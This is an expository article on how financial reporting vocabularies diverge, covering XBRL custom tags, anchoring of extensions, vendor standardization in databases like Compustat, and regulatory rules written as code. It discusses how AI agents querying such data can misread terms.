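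XBRL US (2020) compared a rate of 19 percent for IFRS companies with 17 percent for US GAAP companies and called the difference slight. But the IFRS figure covers only the statements, while the US GAAP figure appears to include the notes. On the statements alone, the 2017 rates were 16 percent for IFRS and 9 percent for US GAAP, and the difference is much larger when the notes are included.

Some custom tags depend more on the software used to prepare the filing than on the company's business. The SEC's 2014 study identified companies that had created more than half of the tags they used, excluding industries such as insurance and real estate, where rates are always high. Smaller companies made up 96 percent of the group. Three outside providers prepared the filings for 64 percent of these smaller companies, and one provider accounted for a third. If the companies had needed custom tags because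 their businesses were unusual, they would probably not have clustered around the same few providers.

XBRL International's *Custom tags decline* (2025) considers the recent fall in custom tags a sign of progress and suggests that the rate among large companies may have stayed flat because the taxonomy has gaps. Both explanations are plausible, but the rate doesn't show whether companies chose accurate tags. It also falls when a company replaces an accurate custom tag with a standard tag that only nearly fits. If a regulator banned custom tags, the rate would drop to zero, but more figures would be tagged with the wrong meaning.

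### Extra information or a way to hide

Some custom tags describe things that a company did not have to disclose. *Perception that All Extensions are Bad is Misperception*, an essay defending custom tags, discusses a note on commitments and contingencies in which half of the reported facts had custom tags. The company had added details that it considered important to understanding its finances. The essay also accepts that some custom tags are unjustified, such as one for total assets. For cases in between, it proposes that companies explain in a tag's documentation why they created it.

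If custom tags carry useful information, analysts should be better at predicting the earnings of companies that use them. Researchers measure this with forecast error (the distance between the forecasts and the actual result) and dispersion (the spread among the forecasts). A simple comparison could mislead, because a complicated company may both need more custom tags and be harder to predict. In *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion*, Johnston (2020) tries to correct for this with instrumental variables, a technique that relies on variation in custom tags from a source unlikely to affect the forecasts directly.

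After this correction, more custom tags were associated with smaller error and dispersion. This result came from tags in the notes, while the relationship was slightly reversed in the main statements. That makes sense if the notes contain company-specific details and the statements contain figures that people mostly want to compare.

Li and Nwaeze (2015), in *The Association between Extensions in XBRL Disclosures and Financial Information Environment*, found that custom tags were associated with a poorer flow of financial information to investors in the early phase of XBRL and a better flow later. Companies may have stopped creating the least useful tags, or investors may have learned to use custom tags.

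But Felo, Kim and Lim found a less favourable result for custom tags in the notes in *Can XBRL detailed tagging of footnotes improve financial analysts’ information environment?* (2018). They compared analysts' forecasts before and after the SEC required companies to tag the individual figures in their notes. Forecast error and dispersion fell after the requirement, but a fall was less likely where companies used custom tags. The value of custom tags in the notes therefore remains unsettled, although the result does not directly contradict Johnston, who compared companies by how much they customized. Both studies concern human analysts, who can open the report and read the sentence around a figure.

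Critics suspect that some companies use custom tags to hide bad results. Fortune's *One step backward for corporate accountability* (2014) explains how this could work. An investor comparing revenue growth across an industry would search for the official revenue tag and miss any company that had created its own. The printed accounts still show the figure, so a custom tag hides it mainly from people and programs that rely on the tags.

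There is stronger evidence that custom tags accompany poor reporting than that managers use them to mislead. Razhap kyzy (2019), in *The Quality of XBRL Structured Financial Statements*, asked whether heavy use of custom tags came from complex operations or from managers trying to manipulate their disclosures. In data for fiscal years 2015 to 2017, heavier use was associated with signs of lower-quality reports. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags, and that companies with excessive use were more likely to receive a comment letter, in which SEC staff question a filing.

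Either a manager who wants to hide something or a disorganized accounting department could produce this pattern. A better test would be whether companies drop an official tag in the year the figure turns bad and return to it when the figure recovers, since neither complexity nor carelessness would explain that timing very well.

### What happens to the figures in between

People who build datasets from filings must decide how to handle custom tags, and their choices can create new misreadings. *Treatment of custom tags* describes one such procedure.

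1. Remove any custom tag whose parts all have official tags, since a program can work with the parts.
2. For each remaining tag, use the company's own file of relationships to find the nearest official concept above it.
3. Collect the official concepts below that one. Leave out those that the company has already used and those with the opposite debit or credit balance.
4. Compare the words in the labels. Accept the best match if at least two keywords agree and they make up at least half of the keywords in the shorter label. If nothing passes, disregard the custom tag.

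Suppose the official candidate is labelled "Labor and related expense". A company's custom tag "Staff costs" shares no words with that label, so the program discards the figure, even though the two may mean the same thing. Another company's custom tag, "Related party labor expense", covers only work done by people or firms connected to the company. It contains all three keywords of the official label, so the match scores 3/3, and the program treats a narrow item as the company's labor cost.

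Anyone reading the filing could see that the company had created the custom tag. In the dataset, the first figure is missing and the second looks like an ordinary official value. An agent that queries the dataset will have no warning of either change unless the builder kept a record of the conversion.

### Adding concepts to the official list

FASB revises its taxonomy every year. The changes proposed for 2024 included adding elements, retiring old ones, clarifying labels and definitions, and improving references to help preparers choose, according to the SEC's *FASB Technical and Other Improvements for 2024 U.S. GAAP Taxonomy* (2023). Custom tags can help with these revisions because they show what companies report but cannot find in the taxonomy.

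XBRL International's draft guide, which has FASB staff among its editors, recommends adding a concept for a common item only if it also meets a real need among users and conforms to the accounting standards. It warns against adding concepts for special interest groups. According to the guide, a fuller list should improve comparability and reduce extensions, but it would also take more work to maintain. Users may find a new, narrower concept no more useful than the wider one they already had.

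Taxonomy updates also come late, partly because taxonomy authors often have to wait until companies have applied a new accounting standard to see what is common practice. Even concepts that a standard clearly requires can miss the yearly release. XBRL US (2026) describes an accounting update, finalized in December 2025, that came too late for the 2026 taxonomy. FASB put the new concepts in a development version, and companies that adopt the update early can create custom tags based on them until the SEC accepts the official ones.

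A correct custom tag becomes an error once the official taxonomy adds a concept for the same item. The SEC's *Inappropriate Use of Custom Tags for Operating Lease Right-of-Use Asset Amortization* (2021) describes this problem with the yearly cost of leased assets. Companies using the 2019 taxonomy had to create their own tag for this cost. The 2020 taxonomy included an official concept, but some companies that had moved to it kept using custom tags. Even when a company switches on time, its data has a break, because last year's figure is under its own tag and this year's is under the official one.

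With a longer list, preparers also have to choose among more concepts that resemble each other. The SEC's *Inappropriate Use of Custom Tags for Provision (Benefit) for Credit Losses* (2024) reports that companies created custom tags for expected losses on unfunded commitments, which are loans that a bank has promised but not yet paid out. An official concept already existed, but its name begins with OffBalanceSheetCreditLossLiability, so a preparer who searched the names for "unfunded" or "commitment" could easily have missed it.

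A hypothetical example shows how the two effects can combine. Suppose a short list of official concepts has none suitable for 12 percent of items, so preparers create a custom tag for each. They choose the wrong official concept for 4 percent of the remaining items. A longer list reduces the gaps to 5 percent of items but raises wrong choices to 9 percent of the rest.

| | Short list | Long list |
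|---|---|---|
| Custom tags | 12% | 5% |
| Wrong official concepts | 0.88 × 0.04 ≈ 3.5% | 0.95 × 0.09 ≈ 8.6% |
| Total | 15.5% | 13.6% |

The total falls, but choices of the wrong official concept more than double. The custom tag rate, the part the SEC publishes, would suggest a large improvement. The result depends on more than the length of the list, since better definitions and search tools could limit the rise in wrong choices.

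### If an agent may add terms

An agent bound to a vocabulary faces the same choice when an instruction mentions something the vocabulary lacks. Suppose a manager asks how much customers have prepaid for cloud storage. Customers have prepaid $60 million in total, $22 million of it for cloud storage, but the vocabulary has a term only for the total. The agent can report $22 million if it is allowed to create a term, but if it has to use an existing one, it may report $60 million, and the manager may not notice the substitution.

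If other agents don't know about the new term, one of them may create a second term for the same $22 million, and a program that adds up the two will get $44 million. A search under either name will miss whatever the company stored under the other. Early filers duplicated official concepts in 40 percent of their extensions, even though they were people who could read the whole list and ask colleagues. This figure is weak evidence of how often a current AI agent would do so, but duplication is likely in any vocabulary where creating a term is easier than finding one.

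Companies' experience suggests some safeguards. Before creating a new term, an agent could be required to list the closest existing terms and explain why each does not fit, much as the more careful large companies did in their definitions. It could link the new term to a broader official one, a practice called anchoring that Europe requires of companies. Where possible, it could instead add a category to an existing term, so that programs that don't recognize the category still count the $22 million as part of customer prepayments.

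Someone else should probably review the terms as well. The 2025 study of excessive custom tags found that companies used proportionally fewer of them after SEC scrutiny, and that the tags the SEC reviewed made reports more informative to investors. An agent may create terms far more often than a company files reports, so people could review only some of the terms, perhaps those that other agents start to reuse.

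The agent may not need a new term if it asks the manager what the figure is for, but a company preparing its accounts cannot ask every future reader the same question.

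## Translating between financial vocabularies

A company that creates a tag can still help readers by stating how the tag relates to an official concept. Mappings like this can also connect whole vocabularies, such as the US GAAP and IFRS taxonomies, or the tags in a filing and the columns of a commercial database. An agent needs a mapping whenever the manager's terms and the data come from different vocabularies.

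### What a mapping asserts

A mapping usually expresses one of four relations. The invented company with $850 million in bonds, a $100 million bank loan and $150 million in leases illustrates most of them.

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Same as | "Gross margin" and the official concept for gross profit |
| Wider than | DebtAndCapitalLeaseObligations includes everything in LongTermDebt, plus the bank loan and the leases |
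| Narrower than | LongTermDebtNoncurrent leaves out the bonds due within the year |
| Overlaps | DebtCurrent and LongTermDebt share the $50 million of bonds due within the year, but each also includes debt that the other leaves out |

A program can swap one term for another only if the link between them is "same as". SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies, therefore separates exact matches from close ones. If term A matches B and B matches C, a program may conclude that A matches C when the matches are exact, but not when they are only close, because small differences can add up.

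Suppose the manager asks for LongTermDebt, the request passes through three other vocabularies before it reaches any data, and every mapping is true.

| Term | Relation to the term before | Value ($ million, invented) |
|---|---|---|
| LongTermDebt | | 850 |
| Borrowings (bonds and bank loans) | Wider | 950 |
| Debt including leases | Wider | 1,100 |
| Lease liabilities | Narrower | 150 |

After two steps, the figure is 29 percent too high. After the third, the agent returns $150 million of leases, none of which belongs in LongTermDebt.

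The agent can avoid the worst of this if the mappings record their direction. Two "wider" steps in a row still lead to a wider term, so the agent could tell the manager that long-term debt is at most $1,100 million. It could also stop before the third step, because a wider step followed by a narrower one doesn't establish how the final term relates to the first. But if the builder recorded all three links as "related", the agent can't tell which steps are safe.

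### Europe's anchoring rule

European rules require companies to record the direction. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) maintains the official taxonomy for listed companies' ESEF reports, which it describes as a starting point from which companies create their own taxonomies (ESMA, 2026). The European Commission's *Marking up and filing rules* (2019) set the conditions for creating them.

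A company first looks for the official concept with the closest accounting meaning, and chooses the narrowest if several seem to fit. It creates an extension only if the closest concept would misrepresent the figure. If the extension appears in one of the main financial statements, the company must anchor it.

1. It links the extension to the official concept with the closest wider meaning.
2. It may also link the extension to the closest narrower concepts. This becomes compulsory if the extension combines several official concepts, although the company can leave out any that are insignificant.
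3. It needs no anchor for an extension that is a subtotal of other items in the same statement.

Each link runs from the wider concept to the narrower one, so the extension is the target of the link from the wider concept and the source of any link to a narrower one. A company that reverses a link marks the narrower concept as the wider one.

In a worked example from XBRL International's draft guide for preparers, a company reports "share capital and share premium" as a single line. Share capital is the nominal value of the shares, and share premium is what investors paid above it. The official taxonomy has a concept for each but none for the two together. The closest wider concept is equity attributable to owners of the parent, so the extension needs anchors to that concept, to share capital and to share premium.

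Suppose the line shows €200 million. A program that has never seen the extension can work out that this amount is part of the owners' equity and includes both share capital and premium. It can then add another company's separate figures for these items, say €20 million and €170 million, and compare the €190 million total with the €200 million. The comparison is valid only if the line contains nothing else. Narrower anchors identify what is in a figure but don't guarantee that the list is complete, because the rule does not require a combined extension to consist entirely of official concepts.

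The closest wider concept can be hard to identify. According to the guide, the correct anchor for an airline's flight equipment is property, plant and equipment. Noncurrent assets is too wide, and "other property, plant and equipment" is wrong because its definition covers only items that the company does not disclose separately.

The exemption for subtotals makes sense because the company must document the arithmetic anyway. In another of the guide's examples, a software company reports £4,101 million from licences and £12,323 million from support, with a subtotal of £16,424 million. A program can work out what the subtotal means from its two parts, which both have anchors.

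An anchor does not imply that the figures below it can be summed. The guide suggests anchoring a count of cancelled treasury shares (shares that a company has bought back) to the official concept for their monetary value, since no closer concept exists. A program that summed everything below an anchor would add 125 million shares to a dollar total unless it checked the data types.

Software can easily check whether an anchor exists, but it can't easily check whether the company chose the closest one. If a company anchored every unusual asset to total assets, its anchors would be true but nearly useless. Other bad anchors are false. The guide describes a company that lists its expenses by nature, such as materials and wages, and has an extension for "external purchases". Cost of sales would be a false anchor for this extension, though it looks reasonable, because it belongs to the presentation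 of expenses by function and the purchases also include services and transport. According to the guide, choosing an anchor may require knowing the intention behind the disclosure and reading the related notes. Anchoring therefore takes much the same judgement as choosing a tag.

Still, anchoring an extension to too broad a concept does less damage than putting a figure under the wrong official concept, because the reader can see that the term is the company's own. Anchors also help across languages. The Commission's rules require labels for extensions only in the language of the report, so a program built for English labels may be able to use only the anchor of a Finnish company's extension.

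The rule has a large gap in the notes to the accounts, where US companies create many of their custom tags. European companies mostly tag whole blocks of text there, and according to XBRL International, companies that choose to create more detailed extensions for their notes do not have to anchor them.

Anchoring would only partly solve the problem of agents creating duplicate terms. If two agents anchor their separate terms for the same $22 million of cloud storage prepayments to the $60 million of customer prepayments, a program can determine that each amount is part of the total, but not that both terms refer to the same prepayments. Their sum is still below $60 million, so no arithmetic check would detect the double counting.

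### Same label, different accounting

Companies may have measured figures differently even when the labels match exactly. For example, the US GAAP and IFRS taxonomies both have a concept labelled research and development expense. A matching program would pair them at once, and an accountant might well approve the match, since both concepts mean the research and development cost that a company charged against its profit for the period.

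US GAAP and IFRS differ on how much research and development spending a company expenses immediately. US GAAP generally requires companies to expense all of it, with exceptions mainly for software. IFRS treats research the same way, but a company must capitalize development costs, which means recording them as an asset, once a project meets six conditions. These include showing that the project is technically feasible and that the company has the resources to finish it. The company later spreads the capitalized cost over the life of the product as amortization.

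Suppose two identical companies each start spending $100 million a year on research and development, half of which meets the IFRS conditions. The company using IFRS amortizes each year's $50 million over the following five years and includes the amortization under the same heading.

| Year | Expense under US GAAP | Expense under IFRS | Asset under IFRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
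| 3 | 100 | 70 | 120 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 150 |

If a manager asks which company invests more in research and development, an agent that compares the two tags in year 1 will answer that the US GAAP company invests twice as much. By year 6 the expenses are equal, but only one company has a $150 million asset.

No fixed conversion factor would correct this, because the ratio between the two expenses changes every year. The agent needs a formula with several inputs. In year 2, for example, it can take the IFRS expense of 60, add the 50 that the company capitalized and subtract the 10 of amortization, which gives the 100 that the company spent. To do this, it needs to find all three figures and know that the IFRS expense includes the amortization. Another IFRS company might report amortization under a different heading, and then subtracting it would be wrong.

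A more careful vocabulary could record that the two concepts have different measurement rules, and a program could then warn the manager. The figures would still not be comparable until somebody converted them.

### What data vendors change

Many investors and researchers take company figures from a data vendor instead of the filings. Vendors map every figure they supply from the filing's vocabulary to their own. *Lost in Standardization* (Du, Huddart and Jiang, 2021) reports that Compustat, S&P's database of company accounts, has about 900 items in its annual dataset. The 2020 US GAAP taxonomy had nearly 2,000 tags for the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement alone. S&P's technical staff told Du, Huddart and Jiang that they did not use the XBRL data at all. Instead, employees read the filings and combined figures according to an internal manual.

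*Data Quality Problems Troubling Business and Financial Researchers* (Liu, 2020) reviews several comparisons between Compustat and the filings. In one, from 2013, Boritz and No searched Compustat for each fact in 150 XBRL filings by 75 companies from 2009 to 2011. They found that 6,279 facts matched (44.3 percent), 677 did not match (4.8 percent) and 7,207 were missing (50.9 percent). Missing facts are to be expected because Compustat's list is much shorter. Among the facts that appeared in both sources, the mismatch rate was 677 / 6,956, or 9.7 percent, about twice the 4.8 percent for all facts. *How significant are the differences in financial data* (Boritz and No, 2020) later extended the comparison to Yahoo! Finance and Google Finance.

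Chychyla and Kogan (2015) compared the values of 30 accounting items in Compustat with those in annual reports, for about 5,000 companies in 2011 and 2012. The values differed significantly for 17 of the 30 items. Differences were more likely in complex items, such as cost of goods sold and gross profit, than in simple ones, such as total assets and net income. Besides standardization, the causes were missing data, typing or rounding errors, and figures that Compustat had not updated after a company restated them. A much smaller study by Tallapally and colleagues also found more differences in cost of goods sold, which differed at 25 of 26 large manufacturers, than in sales, which differed at 7 of 27 large companies.

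Bostwick, Lambert and Donelan (2016), in *A wrench in the COGS*, found that Compustat's figure for cost of goods sold was on average 7.5 percent lower than the one in the financial statements for 2008 to 2011, and its gross margin was 14.3 percent higher. Most of the difference came from a single adjustment for depreciation. For example, if a company has sales of $200 million and a cost of goods sold of $120 million, which includes $9 million of depreciation on its factories, and Compustat takes the depreciation out, the cost falls to $111 million and the gross margin rises from $80 million to $89 million.

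The vendor removes depreciation because some companies include it in the cost of goods sold and others show it separately, so taking it out everywhere makes companies easier to compare. A discrepancy is therefore not necessarily an error. But if the manager wants the margin that the company reported and the agent supplies $89 million, the agent has misread the request, and the number would not look odd. Because Bostwick and colleagues had identified the adjustment, they were able to work out a correction that uses other Compustat data to get closer to the original amounts. Du and colleagues found that outsiders typically can't reconcile some other Compustat entries with the filings because the procedures are too complex.

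These differences can change people's conclusions. Du and colleagues assembled 19,615 annual observations from filings between 2012 and 2018 and calculated each company's accruals, roughly the part of its profit that has not yet arrived as cash. They sorted the companies into five groups by accruals, once with the filed data and once with Compustat's. About 32 percent of the observations fell into different groups depending on the source. An investor who bought the group with the lowest accruals and bet against the group with the highest would have earned 0.67 percent a month using the filed data. Using Compustat's data, the investor would have earned 0.30 percent a month, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

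Tagging errors do not seem to explain the gap, since the results were similar after the researchers excluded filings that broke relevant data quality rules. The published version, *Lost in standardization* (2023), found that the choice of source affected 6 of 21 such patterns in stock returns. Discrepancies were often larger in data from FactSet, a rival vendor, than in Compustat's. An agent could reach opposite answers to the same question by using two respected databases, although a pattern in stock returns over a few years does not test which figures are right.

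Penn State Smeal's *New format leads to enhanced interpretability and consistency of financial data*, an article from the researchers' university, says that over 90 percent of the data items from vendors contain discrepancies. This is hard to reconcile with a mismatch rate of 9.7 percent if both count individual values. The larger number probably counts kinds of item, such as inventory, that had discrepancies for some companies.

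Free websites have disagreed even more. In 2015 Altova's *XBRL Data Quality of SEC Filings in EDGAR* compared the balance sheets of about 6,700 companies on Google Finance, Yahoo Finance and Fidelity. All three sites agreed on total assets for at least 94 percent of companies, but on receivables for only 35 percent and on accounts payable for 2.4 percent. Altova sells XBRL tools, and the sites have changed since then, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between total assets and the other two items. Companies usually print total assets as a single line, which a vendor only has to copy, whereas accounts payable depends on how the vendor groups smaller items.

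Altova also tried to work out which Yahoo line each official tag had gone into. The tag for accrued sales commissions, money a company owes its salespeople, seemed to end up in short-term debt for 30 filings, in accounts payable for 25 and in other liabilities for 4. If a manager used these data to find companies with heavy short-term borrowing, some of the "borrowing" would be unpaid commissions. The tag had the same official definition in every filing, so its meaning changed only after the data left the filings.

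A figure that an agent retrieves from a vendor reflects all these choices. This evidence applies to instructions more directly than the evidence on tagging does, because an agent, like a vendor's customer, looks up a familiar word in somebody else's vocabulary. One simple safeguard is to have the agent name its source and state whether the figure is as filed or standardized.

### Matching terms automatically

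People can carefully map a few hundred terms, but the US GAAP taxonomy alone has more than 17,000, so ontology-matching programs propose the links. They typically compare names, definitions and positions in the hierarchy, and newer ones use a language model to choose among the best candidates. A language model should be able to match terms that share no words, such as "staff costs" and "labor expense".

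Researchers usually score such a program against a reference mapping that experts prepared. Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of correct links that the program found. Suppose the reference has 1,000 links, and a program proposes 900, of which 810 are correct. Its precision is 90 percent and its recall is 81 percent. The 90 wrong links are a bigger problem for an agent than the 190 missing ones, because the agent can notice that it has no translation and ask, but a wrong link looks like any other. If a request passes through two such mappings and the errors are independent, the chance that both links are correct is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

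The program could also score high despite the problem with research and development. If the experts accepted the two expense concepts as equivalent, the program would get credit for a link that produces a misleading comparison.

Names and definitions are not always enough even to identify a figure. Altova describes a company that used the official tag for other noncurrent assets and labelled the line "Investments and sundry assets". Yahoo put the amount under long-term investments, which makes sense only to someone who has read the company's label. In such cases the right mapping depends on the company as well as the tag.

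Comparing values is another way to check a mapping. Du and colleagues chose tags to correspond to Compustat's items and then tested whether those tags fitted better than any others. A similar test could catch many wrong links between two databases that cover the same companies, but it needs a varied sample. For a company with no bank loans and no leases, LongTermDebt, "borrowings" and "debt including leases" all have the same value, so the test could not distinguish between the three mappings.

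### Attempts at a common layer

Mapping ten databases directly to one another takes 45 mappings, while mapping each to one shared vocabulary takes only ten. Each translation then passes through two mappings, one into the shared vocabulary and one out of it, so the shared terms have to be precise enough to keep both accurate.

The Financial Industry Business Ontology (FIBO), created by the EDM Council, an industry association, is the closest of the existing attempts to a full ontology. It defines things such as loans, securities and legal entities, using logical axioms that let a program draw conclusions. A bank can use it to establish that records in two systems describe the same kind of contract. Each bank still has to map its own databases to FIBO, and a shared definition of a loan does not determine how a company should measure development costs.

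FASB's taxonomy of meta-model relationships covers only the US GAAP list. It could make the US GAAP side of a mapping to IFRS more precise, but someone else would have to supply the corresponding IFRS concept and the accounting differences.

The US Financial Data Transparency Act, which became law in December 2022, addresses the data that financial companies and others send to regulators. Nine agencies, including the SEC and the Treasury, wrote joint data standards under the act. The Federal Register (2026) published them on June 25, 2026, and they took effect on October 1. According to the SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026), the standards change no reporting requirement until the agencies take further action, and the agencies will consider adopting them for particular data collections "to the extent feasible".

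The standards are strictest about identifiers. A legal entity gets a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code that stays the same however an agency spells the company's name. In an article for Traders Union, Sureka lists other identifiers for dates, currencies, countries, US states and swaps. According to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the agencies' 2024 proposal also included a common identifier for financial instruments. For certain instruments, Sureka lists a classification code, which can show that two agencies both hold data on a corporate bond, but not that it is the same bond.

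| Common layer | What it standardizes | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Definitions of financial contracts, instruments and entities | Links to each company's databases, and accounting rules |
| FASB's meta-model relationships | Relations among US GAAP concepts | Links to IFRS and to vendors' items |
| Joint standards under the Act | Identifiers, and general requirements for formats and taxonomies | Adoption by each agency, and the definitions of reported items |

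The law defines machine-readable data as data that a computer can easily process "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". To meet this definition, the joint standards call for taxonomies or ontologies that clearly define what the data mean. But according to the text reproduced in XBRL US (2026), that meaning is the one "defined by the underlying regulatory information collection requirements". One agency can therefore define a loan as late after 30 days and another after 90, and both can publish clear, machine-readable definitions.

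Data experts interviewed for FedScoop's *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins* expect fewer errors and more reliable output from AI. This seems likely for identifying companies once the agencies adopt the identifiers, since an agent could then join two agencies' records without guessing from names. For late loans, the agent could at least read both definitions and warn the manager that the totals differ, but the agencies would have to change the reporting rules to make the totals agree.

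## Reporting rules written as code

The US joint data standards leave the meaning of each reported item to the regulators' own rules. These rules tell banks and other firms what to report and how to calculate it. Normally each firm reads the text and builds its own software to follow it, so two firms can apply the same rule differently. Regulators and banks have tried restating some rules as code that every firm can run, so that people have to interpret each rule only once.

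Britain has a strong reason to try writing reporting rules as code. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises more than 50,000 firms and receives about 500,000 scheduled reports a year. The FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting* cites consultancies' estimates that regulatory reports cost UK firms between £1.5 billion and £4 billion a year.

### Two rules in JavaScript

From June to December 2018, the FCA and the Bank of England ran a pilot with six large financial firms, including Barclays and Santander. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes the two rules coded in the pilot. Under the first, no more than 15 percent of the mortgages a firm sells may exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income. The second requires a bank's core capital to be at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Both rules compare a ratio with a fixed limit, which probably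 makes them easier to code than most rules.

1. Specialists in the rules and software engineers worked out the logic together and wrote it in JavaScript, a common programming language.
2. The team put the mortgage data into an existing FCA format, so that the code could find each item under the same name at every firm.
3. The regulator sent the code to the firms over a distributed ledger, a database that several organizations share.
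4. The code ran on each firm's data, and both the firm and the regulator saw whether the firm had complied. The underlying data could stay with the firm.

The pilot showed that the process could work, but because the firms supplied synthetic data, it could not show whether real reports would become more accurate.

The format in step 2 covered only one mortgage report, and the team concluded that a separate format for every report would be impractical. In a further phase in 2019, the team built a broader data model. According to the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, ten UK mortgage reports contained 860 definitions of data points, and the model could describe all ten reports with 160. Firms would have fewer definitions to misread, but if two reports define income slightly differently, merging the definitions changes the meaning of at least one. The team built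 the model in six weeks, and nobody had validated it or used it in live reporting when the assessment came out in January 2020.

### What the programmers had to decide

Even when regulators had meant an instruction to be clear, the pilot team often found that it wasn't detailed enough to code. Somebody had to add assumptions. The mortgage rule shows how much these can matter. In simplified form, the code is:

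share = (mortgages above 4.5 times income) ÷ (all mortgages sold)

The firm complies if the share is 15 percent or less. A hypothetical bank sells 1,000 mortgages in a quarter, of which 140 are for more than 4.5 times income and 20 are for exactly 4.5 times. Another 100 are renewals with no extra borrowing, all below 4.5 times income.

| Reading of the rule | Share | Complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Count loans above 4.5 times income | 140 / 1,000 = 14.0% | Yes |
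| Also count loans at exactly 4.5 times | 160 / 1,000 = 16.0% | No |
| Count loans above 4.5 times, but leave out renewals | 140 / 900 = 15.6% | No |

The word "exceed" rules out the middle reading, but the one-sentence version of the rule doesn't specify whether a renewal is a sale. A reader might never notice the omission, but a programmer has to decide which records to count, and may ask the regulator or just guess.

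The team sorted problems with definitions into four types. The examples here are invented.

- The definition includes something its author meant to exclude, such as renewals.
- It excludes something its author meant to include. A definition of income as salary, for instance, leaves out the profits of self-employed borrowers.
- It relies on a term that is itself unclear. A mortgage could count as "sold" when the customer accepts the offer or when the bank pays out the money.
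- The firm understands the definition but lacks the information to apply it. A rule might treat second homes differently when the bank has never asked whether the borrower owns another.

Formal definitions can help with the first three types, but a firm needs better records to fix the last. The team also pointed out that every definition relies on other terms that need definitions too, so in theory no definition is completely unambiguous. In practice, people can stop defining terms once they reach ones that everyone understands.

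The specialists and engineers settled the pilot's ambiguities themselves. The pilot would have been more informative if each firm had coded the two rules separately before seeing the shared version. Comparing the versions would have shown how many misreadings the shared code prevented.

Accounting terms proved harder to code. About half of the definitions in FINREP, the European framework for banks' financial reports, lead directly back to accounting standards. But the team found that some rules linking one term to another could not be coded unambiguously. Banks also adjust some totals by hand. If managers expect a recession and add £20 million to the bank's provision for bad loans, that amount doesn't belong to any particular loan, so code that starts from individual loan records will miss it.

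### How much interpretation costs

The second phase surveyed firms about their staff costs. Large firms spent on average about £1.15 million a year on mortgage reporting. About 15 percent of that went on interpreting the rules, and about two-thirds on preparing data and producing reports. The team then estimated what a large firm would spend if the regulator published the rules as code and a central body ran the system.

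| Annual cost to a large firm (£ thousand) | Current | With coded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the rules | 170 | 60 |
| Preparing data | 320 | 330 |
| Producing reports | 440 | 220 |
| Sending reports | 70 | 30 |
| Handling queries | 140 | 110 |
| Share of the central body's costs | 0 | 361 |
| Total, as published | 1,140 | 1,118 |

Interpreting the rules would cost 65 percent less, but the total cost would fall by only 2 percent. The estimates excluded most technology costs. A firm would still not have recovered its setup costs after ten years.

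The assessment nevertheless lists inconsistent interpretation among the biggest cost drivers. This may be because misreadings also lead to queries and corrections, which the survey counted under other headings. Most of the projected savings come from producing reports once in a central system, which a shared reading of the rules makes possible.

The business case looked better under other assumptions. A firm would recover its costs by the third year if the project reused existing open standards, or by the seventh year if it covered three areas of reporting instead of one. But in the three-area forecast, the two added areas eventually save about £1 million and £1.2 million a year, compared with £99,000 for mortgages, although the text describes the costs and benefits of all three as similar. The team considered the idea promising enough for more investment but did not recommend a particular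 way to build it.

### One reading for the derivatives market

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) applies the same approach to derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In ISDA's Digital Regulatory Reporting, firms agree on how to read a reporting rule and share code that follows that reading. The code uses the Common Domain Model, a shared digital description of derivatives trades and what happens to them over time.

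Derivatives reporting rules are a good candidate for coding because firms often have to include the same trade in several reports. The UK firms in the FCA survey sent derivatives reports to an average of seven jurisdictions and spent about six times as much on them as on mortgage reports, though only four firms answered this part of the survey.

A simplified, invented example shows how a shared reading of a reporting rule could work. The rule asks for "the notional amount" of an interest rate swap, the sum on which the two sides calculate the interest they owe each other. One swap's notional amount starts at $100 million and falls by $20 million a year over five years.

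1. The firms compare readings. In the second year, the original amount is $100 million, the current amount is $80 million and the average over the life of the swap is $60 million. Each is a possible answer.
2. They agree to report the current amount and record their reasons.
3. They write the logic in terms of the shared model: find the latest scheduled amount that took effect on or before the reporting date, and return it with its currency.
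4. Each firm links its own trade records to the model.
5. Every firm runs the same code, which should return $80 million.

The agreement covers steps 1 to 3, but firms can still make mistakes at step 4. If a bank's system stores the original amount in one place and later reductions in another, and its staff link the shared code only to the original amount, the code will return $100 million. The code is correct, but the bank has given it the wrong meaning of "amount". This is the same kind of error as a bad mapping between two financial databases.

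The UK project tested part of this process with ISDA. The participants wrote formal rules for four data points in two derivatives reports, linked the rules to the Common Domain Model, and then linked the model to test files of the firms' operational data. The test suggested that one model could serve several reports, but four data points are too few to estimate accuracy. In early 2020, the industry had not yet widely adopted the model, while FpML, an older standard for describing derivatives, was already common.

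### When everyone makes the same mistake

Sharing an interpretation does not by itself make it more likely to be right. If 50 banks read a new rule separately and each has a 10 percent chance of misreading it, on average 5 banks will be wrong. If one team with the same 10 percent chance reads the rule for all of them, the average is still 5, but there is a 90 percent chance that no bank is wrong and a 10 percent chance that all 50 are.

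A shared team should do better than a typical bank, because it can draw on more specialists and spend longer on each rule. But its mistakes may also be harder to notice. When 5 banks out of 50 report unusual figures, the regulator can ask them why. When all 50 make the same mistake, none of them stands out. If the regulator finds separate mistakes after two quarters on average and a shared one after twelve, the expected number of wrong quarterly reports is:

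| Who reads the rule | Chance of a misreading | Expected wrong reports |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank separately | 10% | 50 × 0.10 × 2 = 10 |
| One team | 10% | 50 × 0.10 × 12 = 60 |
| One team | 2% | 50 × 0.02 × 12 = 12 |
| One team | 1% | 50 × 0.01 × 12 = 6 |

With these invented delays, the team has to be at least six times as reliable as a typical bank to reduce the number of wrong reports. Once somebody finds the mistake, though, the team can correct it for everyone in a single update.

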